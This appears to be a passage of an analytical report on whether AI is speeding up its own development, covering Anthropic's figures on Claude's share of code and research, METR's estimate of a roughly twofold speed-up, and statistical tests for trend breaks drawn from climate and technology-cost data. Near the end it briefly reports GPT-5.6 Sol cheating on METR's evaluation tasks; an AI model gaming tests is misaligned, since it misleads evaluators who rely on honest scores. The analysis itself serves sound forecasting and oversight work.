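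By mid-November, Epoch AI listed two newer AI models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of the index. Earlier that month, it had switched the ECI to a Bayesian model. Analysts will need to recalculate the older scores with the new method to find out whether these two AI models continue the trend of 14 points a year. Otherwise, a change in the method could look like a change in the pace of progress.

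## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Epoch AI's index shows one change of pace around 2024 and steady progress since. Some of Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that another change is under way, because AI now does much of the work of building AI. In June, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public risk report from August as saying that AI was speeding up the company's research "not yet by a factor of 2". All three statements can be true, because the share of code Claude writes and the share of research it leads don't measure how much faster the research is going.

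### What each figure counts

Claude's share of merged code (code that a company has accepted into its shared codebase) measures activity. Suppose Anthropic's engineers still write 20,000 lines a month, and Claude adds 80,000 that nobody would otherwise have written. Claude's share would be 80%, but the next model might not be ready any sooner.

The 26% is the share of the work of making Anthropic's models that Claude "led" in August. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, explains that Anthropic divided this work into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate each month how much of each one it did, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" if it takes a high-level request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. The share at this level was 1% in March and 12% in May. No part of the work was fully automated. Claude's ratings matched those of staff exactly 59%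 of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly 35% of the time.

The share of tasks above a threshold can jump even when the underlying change is gradual. Suppose the true levels of the tasks form a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. Raising every task by 0.84 of a level would then lift the share above the threshold from 1% to 26%.

| Figure | Value | What it measures |
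|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | over 80% | activity |
| Research and development that Claude leads | 26% | share of work |
| Speed-up of research due to AI, August risk report | below 2-fold | rate of progress, from one cause |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | rate of progress, from all causes |

### When the other half sets the pace

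Suppose two equally large teams work side by side for ten weeks, one writing code and the other designing and interpreting experiments. The project needs both. If AI takes over the coding and finishes it on the first day, it does half the work, but the project still takes ten weeks because the experiments take as long as before.

The project speeds up only if the programmers can help with the experiments. If they are as good at experiments as the other team, the remaining work takes five weeks and the pace doubles. More generally, if AI does a share $s$ of the work instantly and everyone moves to the remaining work, the pace rises by a factor of $1/(1-s)$.

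| Share of work done by AI | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |

Raising the share from 1% to 26% increases the pace by only a third, while raising it from 80% to 90% doubles the pace. A fast-rising share is therefore weak evidence of faster progress while the share is low, but a small rise could speed up progress a great deal once the share is high.

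Anthropic's 26% doesn't translate directly into a pace of 1.35. People still have to approve the work that Claude leads, which takes time, but Claude also helps with most of the work it doesn't lead. Epoch AI's map of 62 tasks at frontier companies, which Globaia reproduces, suggests where the slow half might be. AI already leads in writing code, reviewing it and launching training runs, but people still choose what to work on, what to release and how to allocate computing power.

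The same arithmetic can reconcile very large gains in productivity with a modest gain in pace. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall pace rises by

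$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

With $s$ at 55% and $k$ at 12, the pace doubles. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain in productivity. A $k$ of 6 would have made the pace 1.85 times the original, so doubling people's productivity on those tasks would have raised the overall pace by only 9%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

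The main evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR fitted one trend to the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to those since. The scores rose by about 15 points a year in the earlier period and 29 in the later one. METR's estimates of the speed-up vary with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
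| The same measure under alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| AECI scores of models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (plausibly 1.3–3) |

Globaia's summary that progress has about doubled therefore matches METR's conclusion, but that conclusion covers only "well-specified" tasks at one company. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that these are tasks a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work might have sped up less.

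Globaia and Mowshowitz both say that METR's figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz puts that system card's figure at about 1.7, and the estimate in the slightly earlier card for Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.5 or more. The three newest unreleased models finished training between July and October, so they extend the window as well as adding cases. But the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval, so there would be a substantial speed-up even without the new models.

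Adding other developers' models makes a bigger difference, reducing the extra speed from 90% to 40%. METR offers two explanations. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, its own models understate how fast the field was advancing, and 40% is closer to the truth. If competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, those models' scores overstate past progress, and 40% is too low. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from METR's data on Anthropic, because that depends on how other companies trained their models.

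METR's report lists possible errors in both directions. It could overstate the speed-up if METR has underestimated causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could understate the speed-up if the recent rise in some growth rates continues, or if the AECI misses some of the growth in real-world impact.

Outsiders can't weigh most of these possibilities themselves because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's full report, which is about 100 pages long. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment about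 the role of AI, which is the part of the assessment that matters most here.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026. If the overall pace doubled, and we credit AI with 80% of the percentage increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. If we instead credit AI with 80% of a doubling, the figure is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, which the AI Futures Project uses in its forecasts. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to be between 2.25 and 2.4 times the old rate, depending on the method. METR's estimate of the total is therefore compatible with Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research.

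However, the August statement sounded more certain than the analysis behind it. Brinsa reports that the private version of the risk report put its central estimate just below 2 but added that the true figure was plausibly above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the October assessment, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. When estimates are this close to 2, a small change in method can determine whether a company is above or below the threshold.

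The 80% figure is much less certain than the speed-up itself. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out one cause but leaves many others. It also found interviews and staff surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace, but surveys are weak evidence of this. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to give calibrated answers. The 12-fold productivity figure has similar problems, as it comes partly from informal polls on the workplace messaging service Slack.

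The timing also complicates the explanation, because the speed-up began in late 2025, when Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role then and that AI's contribution has grown since. If so, either the total pace should have kept rising during 2026 or the contribution of other causes must have weakened as AI's grew. A single trend line from October 2025 onwards can't show which happened. According to Globaia, writers at the publication Scheme point out that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does.

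### Has the whole field sped up, or only Anthropic?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread, suggests a different cause for the jump. On the public ECI, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Each company would then have sped up once, and the lead would have passed from one to the other without the frontier speeding up twice.

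This explanation fits the steady progress at the frontier that Epoch AI measured up to June 2026. It also shows how a real doubling at one company can happen without the field accelerating. It is less convincing for the whole of 2026, because METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI based on internal evidence it saw. Both explanations could be right if reinforcement learning caused the initial rise and AI assistance sustained it.

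The latest public scores don't settle the question. Globaia puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the ECI, 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5 from about five months earlier. That pace would be nearly twice the earlier rate, but Epoch AI changed its method in between, which could account for some of the gain.

Greater spending could also explain part of Anthropic's progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out the spending explanation, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

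AI companies have had more revenue to spend, but growth in their combined revenue is a misleading guide to whether any one company's growth is accelerating. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows at a faster rate even if each company's growth rate stays the same.

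### Real tasks at OpenAI

Companies' records of their own work can be used to check benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly data on how often its AI systems completed real research tasks of different lengths. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Naam read the series from January to July as flat. He now reports slow growth from June to October, based on a longer series that OpenAI published in November using a revised method.

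He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. An estimate from the ECI would be 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

OpenAI drew a more optimistic conclusion in *Research acceleration*, saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim and the 16-minute figure use different standards, so they may not conflict. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours. If it falls half as steeply, the 50% horizon is 27 hours. Human direction also makes longer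 tasks possible. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours.

Naam's evidence is valuable because it comes from work that people needed done. It gives good reason to doubt that a company can hand over jobs as long as an AI's benchmark horizon. It is weaker evidence about the rate of improvement, because people choose which tasks to give to AI. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks in January. By July, it succeeds on 90% of similar tasks, so researchers also give it harder one-hour tasks, and it completes 70% of those. If half the July tasks are the harder kind, the overall success rate is still 80%, although the system has improved.

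OpenAI's results also do not contradict METR's findings at Anthropic. They come from a different company and measure success on individual tasks, not how fast new models improve. A researcher who can try ten times as many ideas may make faster progress even if AI needs help with most of them.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, progress may not keep accelerating. Better AI makes research faster, but each further improvement may be harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues studied this in September 2026 by measuring elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes their approach as measuring the overall response, whereas its own model derives that response from the individual tasks of AI research.

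Tadepalli asks whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. His equation adds an exponent, $\lambda$, to the one from the debate over whether ideas are getting harder to find:

$$\dot A = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI technology and $R$ is research output. If $\lambda$ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. As before, a higher $\beta$ makes further growth harder.

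AI can raise $R$ in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do eventually hold everything up, as in the case of the two teams. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both of these returns are greater than 1:

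$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

When technology advances by 1%, efficiency rises by $\eta$% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by $\mu$%. The parameter $\sigma$ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. If $\sigma$ is zero, automating half the tasks can at most double research output, as in the worked case. Tadepalli uses a $\sigma$ of 0.61, which raises the limit to 5.9 times the original output.

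He estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the return on efficiency at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from their ranges of uncertainty, the feedback sustained itself in 49% of draws. This suggests that the data don't determine whether the feedback sustains itself, since a small change in the return on efficiency would change the answer.

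The speed of the acceleration also varies enormously within that range. In the long run of the model, if efficiency is the tighter limit, doubling all the research done so far changes the growth rate of AI technology by a factor of $2^{r_E-1}$:

| Return on efficiency | Change in the growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | −32% |
| 1.07 | +5% |
| 2.52 | +187% |

Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. The feedback never sustained itself in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fastest fifth. The capability estimate depends on METR's time horizon, with a doubling time of four to seven months, so it has the same problems of window and task choice. The model also leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

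We can't infer from METR's doubling whether either return exceeds 1, because Anthropic did not hold its staff and hardware fixed while METR was measuring. A company that keeps adding staff and hardware can keep improving its models quickly even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

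## How can a forecaster test whether a trend reading is robust?

METR analysed the scores in several ways and found a speed-up at Anthropic each time, but its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. A forecaster can check any trend reading like this, by analysing the same data in different ways. The best examples come from global temperature and the cost of industrial products, because both have much longer records than AI.

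### A breakpoint at a known date

The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, compares one straight line through a whole series with two separate lines, one on each side of a suspected breakpoint. Let $S$ be the sum of squared errors around the single line, $S_1$ and $S_2$ the sums around the separate lines, $k$ the number of parameters in each line (two, for height and slope) and $n$ the number of observations. The test statistic is

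$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n - 2k)}$$

The numerator of $F$ is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator measures the remaining noise. The p-value is the chance that a steady series with random noise would produce an $F$ at least this large. Researchers usually want it below 5% before they claim a break.

In the 2010s, many people argued that global warming had paused or slowed after 1998, an unusually hot year. *Global temperature evolution* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill, 2017) tests for a break in 2001, where others had placed the start of the slowdown. In HadCRUT, a widely used British temperature record, separate trend lines before and after 2001 have clearly different slopes. But separate lines can also differ in height, so they have two more parameters than a single line, and a simple comparison of slopes accounts for only one. The Chow test accounts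 for both, and it shows no significant break in HadCRUT (p = 6.4%) or in the record of the US agency NOAA (p = 29.5%). When the two lines are required to meet in 2001, the change in slope does not reach even 80% confidence in any of five temperature records.

These p-values are valid only if the analyst picks the date without looking at the data. People had picked the start of the slowdown because temperatures after it looked flat, so even the p-value of 6.4% is too low.

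### Why searching demands a stricter threshold

Rahmstorf and colleagues compare the problem to testing dice. Getting two ones on a single throw of two dice is some evidence that the dice are loaded, because the chance with fair dice is 1 in 36. But in 25 throws of fair dice, the chance of getting two ones at least once is about half.

Researchers simulated 10,000 temperature records from 1972 to 2014 with steady warming and realistic noise. They then counted how many contained at least one 14-year stretch with as little warming as the real record had from 2001 to 2014.

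| Temperature record | Chance for one randomly chosen period | Chance of at least one such period in the record |
|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT | under 2% | 31% |
| NASA | under 10% | 73% |

A slowdown that looks very unlikely for a single period is therefore quite ordinary somewhere in a whole record. Even 31% is too low, because the simulation fixes the length at 14 years, and people also chose that length after seeing the data. For another supposed slowdown, from 2000 to 2012, 96% of the steady-warming simulations based on NASA's data contained a period at least as slow.

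The Quandt-Andrews test corrects for having searched many dates for a break in the trend. The analyst calculates the test statistic at every possible break date, except those near the ends of the series, and keeps the largest value. The threshold for that value is based on the largest values that the same search produces in series with no break.

In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) used a test of this type to look for an acceleration in warming. They fitted two joined lines to the HadCRUT temperature record from 1970 to 2023 and divided the change in slope by its standard error. This ratio was largest with a breakpoint in 2012, where the slope rises by 53%, from 0.019 to 0.029 °C a year.

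| | Test statistic | Increase in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1.53 | 53% |
| Needed if the date was known beforehand | 2.01 | about 70% |
| Needed after a search over dates | 3.11 | 107% |

The observed change falls short of both thresholds. Searching raises the bar from an increase of about 70% to more than a doubling.

An analyst can use the lower threshold if the date comes from outside the series, for example from satellite data. For AI, the release of the first reasoning models in September 2024 could be such a date, but only if the analyst would have chosen it without seeing the benchmark scores.

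Epoch AI found its April 2024 breakpoint in the ECI by searching over possible dates. Its published fit scores imply that the squared errors around the straight line were about 1.7 times those around the bent line. With 17 models, this gives a test statistic of about 3.2, well above the 2.14 threshold for a known date in a series this short. The threshold for a searched date would have to come from simulations of this particular series. If it were close to the 3.11 threshold for temperature, the bend would only just pass.

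Both tests can also go wrong if neighbouring errors are alike. Warm years tend to follow warm years, so several hot years in a row are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated observations. When Beaulieu and colleagues ignored this, they found a spurious acceleration in 2012. Data on AI models have a similar problem, because successive models from one company share data and training methods.

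A trend may have changed even if a test finds no significant change. Beaulieu and colleagues could have detected a 2010 increase in the rate of warming by 2024 only if the increase was at least 84%. For an increase in 2015, with only nine years of later data, the minimum was 133%. By 2040, a 2010 increase of 39% would be large enough to detect. A statement that AI progress shows "no significant change" over the past few months is therefore nearly uninformative unless it includes the size of change that the test could have detected.

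### Removing known sources of noise

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, reached the opposite conclusion about warming by reducing the noise from volcanic eruptions, changes in the sun, and El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. Researchers measure all three independently of global temperature. Foster and Rahmstorf estimated how much each had affected it since 1950 and subtracted the effects. They then tested a straight line against a steadily steepening curve (a quadratic) and against a line with one bend, using five temperature records.

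| Data | Straight line against quadratic | Straight line against one bend |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | below 95% confidence | below 95% confidence |
| Adjusted | above 98% in all five records | above 99% in all five records |

Even with 2024 added, the raw data give the same result as in Beaulieu and colleagues' study. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the raw data are too noisy to show an acceleration of this size until they are adjusted.

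The new result depends on how good the adjustment is. Foster and Rahmstorf had published the basic method in 2011, when it showed no acceleration, so they can't have invented it to get this result, though they did change some details, such as the index of El Niño. A bigger weakness is that their tests ignore the uncertainty in the adjustment, as Lenssen (2026) points out in *How robust is our accelerometer?* The true confidence must therefore be lower than 98%, by an unknown amount. The result also depends heavily on the two most recent years. Without 2023 and 2024, only two of the five records reach 95%, and Foster and Rahmstorf concede that some of El Niño's warmth may remain in those years after the adjustment.

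Warming has sped up, but the size of the increase is less certain. *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the rate rose from around 0.2 °C to 0.35 °C per decade. The 0.35 °C figure comes from the bent line, while the quadratic gives a current rate of only 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade. Foster and Rahmstorf prefer the bent line because it agrees better with simple ten-year trends, but their tests only reject steady warming and don't show which alternative is right.

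The tests also don't explain the change, which limits their value for forecasting. In a comment on Lenssen's article, Foster stressed that the world will pass 1.5 °C by 2030 *if* the pace of the last decade continues, and that whether that pace continues depends on why the decade warmed so fast.

A forecaster can also reduce noise by choosing a different measure. In 2024, one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre argued that satellite and ocean measurements already showed the Earth's heating rate increasing, because these measurements fluctuate less from year to year than surface temperature does.

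A comparable adjustment for AI would remove the effect of the computation a model uses per answer. The forecaster would need a separate measurement of that computation for each model, and would have to decide how to adjust for it before anyone sees how the adjustment changes the trend.

### Running every defensible analysis

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. Here is a small grid for testing whether METR's time horizon has grown faster since 2024:

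| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| Models included | record-setting models | main releases of the three leading companies |
| Measure | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
| Curve | two joined lines | two separate lines |

This makes 16 combinations, or specifications. Each produces one ratio, the later growth rate divided by the earlier one. A specification curve shows the 16 ratios in order of size, with marks underneath showing which options produced each one. If all the low ratios share the same option, the reader can see which choice has the most influence on the result.

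A forecaster can build a simpler grid from the horizons in METR's January table and Barry's alternative figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Each ratio below compares growth from the starting model to Claude Opus 4.6 with growth from GPT-4 to that starting model. A ratio above 1 means growth sped up.

| Recent period starts with | All tasks | Private tasks only | Private tasks, adjusted for errors in length |
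|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| o3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Across the full set of tasks, growth sped up whichever model starts the recent period. On private tasks, it sped up only if the period starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The claim that growth accelerated in 2025 therefore depends on both the task set and the starting model, and an analyst could argue for or against it by reporting only one cell of the grid. Because each ratio uses just three models, the grid can show how sensitive the reading is to these choices, but not which reading is right.

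The share of specifications that agree depends on which ones the forecaster includes, so it isn't a probability. Five of the nine ratios are above 1, but this doesn't make the chance of an acceleration 56%. Without the GPT-5 row, the share would be four out of six, or 67%, with no change in AI. The ratios also use mostly the same data. If METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on all tasks is too high, all three ratios in that column are too high.

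Foster and Rahmstorf's temperature tests are an even clearer example. Five records, two tests, and raw or adjusted data give 20 specifications, half of which show a significant acceleration. That 50% is meaningless, because it would stay the same with ten records and rise to two thirds with a second adjustment method that worked as well. Whether the acceleration is significant depends entirely on whether the data are adjusted, not on which record or test is used.

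To estimate how likely a steady trend would be to produce the observed results, an analyst can simulate many steady series, run the whole grid on each one, and count how often the results lean as far towards a speed-up as the real ones do. This accounts for the overlap between specifications. But the analyst still has to decide which options are defensible, because including many poor ones can hide a real change and including too few can exaggerate it.

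### Backtests on other technologies

A trend can pass all these tests and still predict the future poorly. A backtest checks this directly by fitting a method to earlier data and scoring its predictions on later data. Epoch AI did this for AI using expanding-window validation, but with only a few years of results, while studies of other technologies can draw on decades of data.

These studies often compare two rules. Under a general version of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Nagy and colleagues tested both rules and several alternatives in 2013. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their result that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

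Wright's law and Moore's law perform so similarly partly because they often make the same prediction. If cumulative production grows as $e^{gt}$ and cost falls as cumulative production to the power $-w$, then cost falls as $e^{-wgt}$, which is Moore's law. A later backtest, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two rules' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence for a forecast.

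Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average change per year and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The shocks are permanent, so a year of unusually fast progress lowers all later costs too.

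A forecaster estimates $\mu$ from the last $m$ yearly changes and extends it $\tau$ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. First, $\tau$ new shocks will occur, and they add $\tau K^2$ to the expected squared error. Second, the estimate of $\mu$ is itself uncertain, with a variance of $K^2/m$. This error repeats every year, so after $\tau$ years it is $\tau$ times as large and its square is $\tau^2$ times as large. In units of $K^2$, the expected squared error is therefore

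$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

For a forecast five years ahead, the squared error is $5 + 25/5 = 10$ with $m = 5$ and $5 + 25/20 = 6.25$ with $m = 20$. The longer window cuts the squared error by 37.5% and the typical error, its square root, by 21%. No window can bring the squared error below 5, because future shocks can't be predicted from past data.

The forecaster also has to estimate $K$. If we measure the errors against that estimate instead of the true $K$, the formula is multiplied by $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is 2 for $m = 5$ and 1.12 for $m = 20$. A short window therefore makes the forecast less accurate and its likely error harder to estimate.

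The formula gives a simple check on claims that a trend has changed. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with a $K$ of 0.15. With $m = 20$, the typical error after five years is $0.15 \times \sqrt{6.25}$, or 0.375 on the logarithmic scale. A price between about half and twice the forecast would be consistent with an unchanged trend.

### When the long window spans a break

The formula favours long windows because it assumes that $\mu$ never changes. Suppose instead that the yearly rate changed by $\Delta$ five years ago. A window of five years contains only the new rate, but three quarters of a 20-year window comes from before the change, so the estimate is off by $0.75\Delta$. Over a five-year forecast this adds up to $3.75\Delta$, and the squared error in units of $K^2$ becomes

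$$6.25 + 14.1\left(\frac{\Delta}{K}\right)^2$$

The short window, which has a squared error of 10, is better if $\Delta$ is more than about half of $K$. For solar panels, $\Delta$ would be that large if the yearly fall changed from 10% to about 2% or 18%. The cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, with a $K$ of 0.24, so a change of a quarter in the rate would be enough. If that rate had doubled, the long window would have a squared error of 67.

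Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies by forecasting from each possible past date as if later data didn't exist. With a window of $m = 5$ and a horizon of up to 20 years, this produced 6,391 forecasts. When they lengthened the window, the errors kept shrinking up to $m = 16$, the longest they report in detail, roughly as they would if rates never changed. The data had some clear breaks, but they were too small or too rare to make short windows better on average.

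The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well. In the example above, their extended formula gives a squared error of 16 with $m = 5$ and 11 with $m = 20$, so the long window still has the smaller error.

There are several reasons not to apply this backtest directly to AI. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to drop. They report that their basic results don't depend on which data they include, but the backtest is still weak evidence about technologies that stop improving. Most of the remaining 53 are chemicals, and all the data are costs or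 prices. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest improver, fell by 0.84 a year on the logarithmic scale. METR's time horizon has grown by about 1.9 a year on the same scale since 2023, and Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks.

The random walk may also be the wrong model for AI scores. It treats every shock as permanent, in which case the best estimate of the growth rate uses only the first and last points of the window. But much of the noise in METR's horizons is measurement error, which doesn't carry over to the next AI model. With noise of that kind, fitting a line through all the AI models gives a better estimate than comparing the first and last.

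The backtests therefore support using a long window by default, and anyone who wants a short one should have to justify it. For AI, the evidence of a faster pace since 2024 may be enough to justify a short window. A five-year window ending in late 2026 would include more than two years from before the pace changed.

### How soon would anyone notice an acceleration?

In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, a search usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times its baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold speed-up took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

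Epoch AI writes in its summary for general readers that the method can "reliably detect" a doubling and could serve as an early warning, but leaves out the 38% false alarm rate. Ho and colleagues are more careful in the paper. They call the method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has just doubled, and that the search would catch nine out of ten real doublings. An alarm should raise that estimate to only 21%, but the absence of an alarm should lower it to less than 2%. A search with this many false alarms is therefore much better at ruling out a doubling than at confirming one.

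The months it takes to detect a change in an AI trend aren't directly comparable with the decades it takes in climate data, because the tests use different thresholds. Beaulieu and colleagues set theirs so that a steady series would trigger a false alarm only 5% of the time. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms for AI, but it would delay the detection of real accelerations. The simulations also assume a single, sudden change, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

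### Rules fixed in advance

The simplest protection against a misleading search is to write down the rules before the data arrive. Here is how that could look for the ECI:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | the ECI, with old and new scores recalculated by the same method |
| Models included | public models that set a record |
| Window for the trend | September 2024 to December 2026 |
| Date of the test | 31 December 2027 |
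| Speed-up | the gain in 2027 is above the range that covers 95% of simulated steady series |
| Slowdown | the gain in 2027 is below that range |
| No detectable change | the gain in 2027 is inside that range |

The rule treats speed-ups and slowdowns alike. Beaulieu and colleagues do the same for temperature, because testing only for an increase after the data have already suggested one overstates its significance. The rule also allows only one test. An analyst who checks every month has twelve chances of a false alarm in a year and needs a stricter threshold, as does one who searches over dates.

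If a rule turns out to be bad, it is reasonable to break it openly, as Zhu did with the August prices. A forecaster can reduce the need for this by planning for likely problems, such as Epoch AI changing its method or the benchmarks becoming too easy.

Before publishing the rules, the forecaster should also simulate series in which the pace changes. If series with a doubled pace would often fall inside the range for steady progress, one year is too short, and the test date should be later.

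## How much do these choices move forecasts of AI progress?

If a time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, it reaches a target on

$$\text{date} = \text{start} + D \times \log_2\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current horizon}}$$

where $D$ is the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours when Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away. The table applies METR's three doubling times, which differ only in how far back the data go. It also includes a one-year horizon and the 125-year horizon that Moss associates with an automated coder.

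| Doubling time | One month | One year | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 | August 2029 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2028 | March 2031 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | February 2028 | January 2030 | October 2033 |

The choice of window moves the one-month date by 13 months and the 125-year date by more than four years. The shift is larger for the later date because an error in the doubling time is repeated in every remaining doubling. An error in the current horizon usually matters less. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the forecast date is one doubling time later, however distant the target. Starting from the 7 hours 11 minutes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on private tasks delays every date in the table by two to five months.

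Some errors in the level are much larger than twofold. METR (2026) got three very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating. Assuming horizons double every 131 days from the date of METR's report, 26 June, they would reach one month in November 2027 if cheating counts as failure, and in December 2026 if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed one month.

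The forecasts also depend on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, which is 7.2 doublings short of a month. At 80% success, the three forecast dates for a one-month horizon become November 2027, August 2028 and December 2029.

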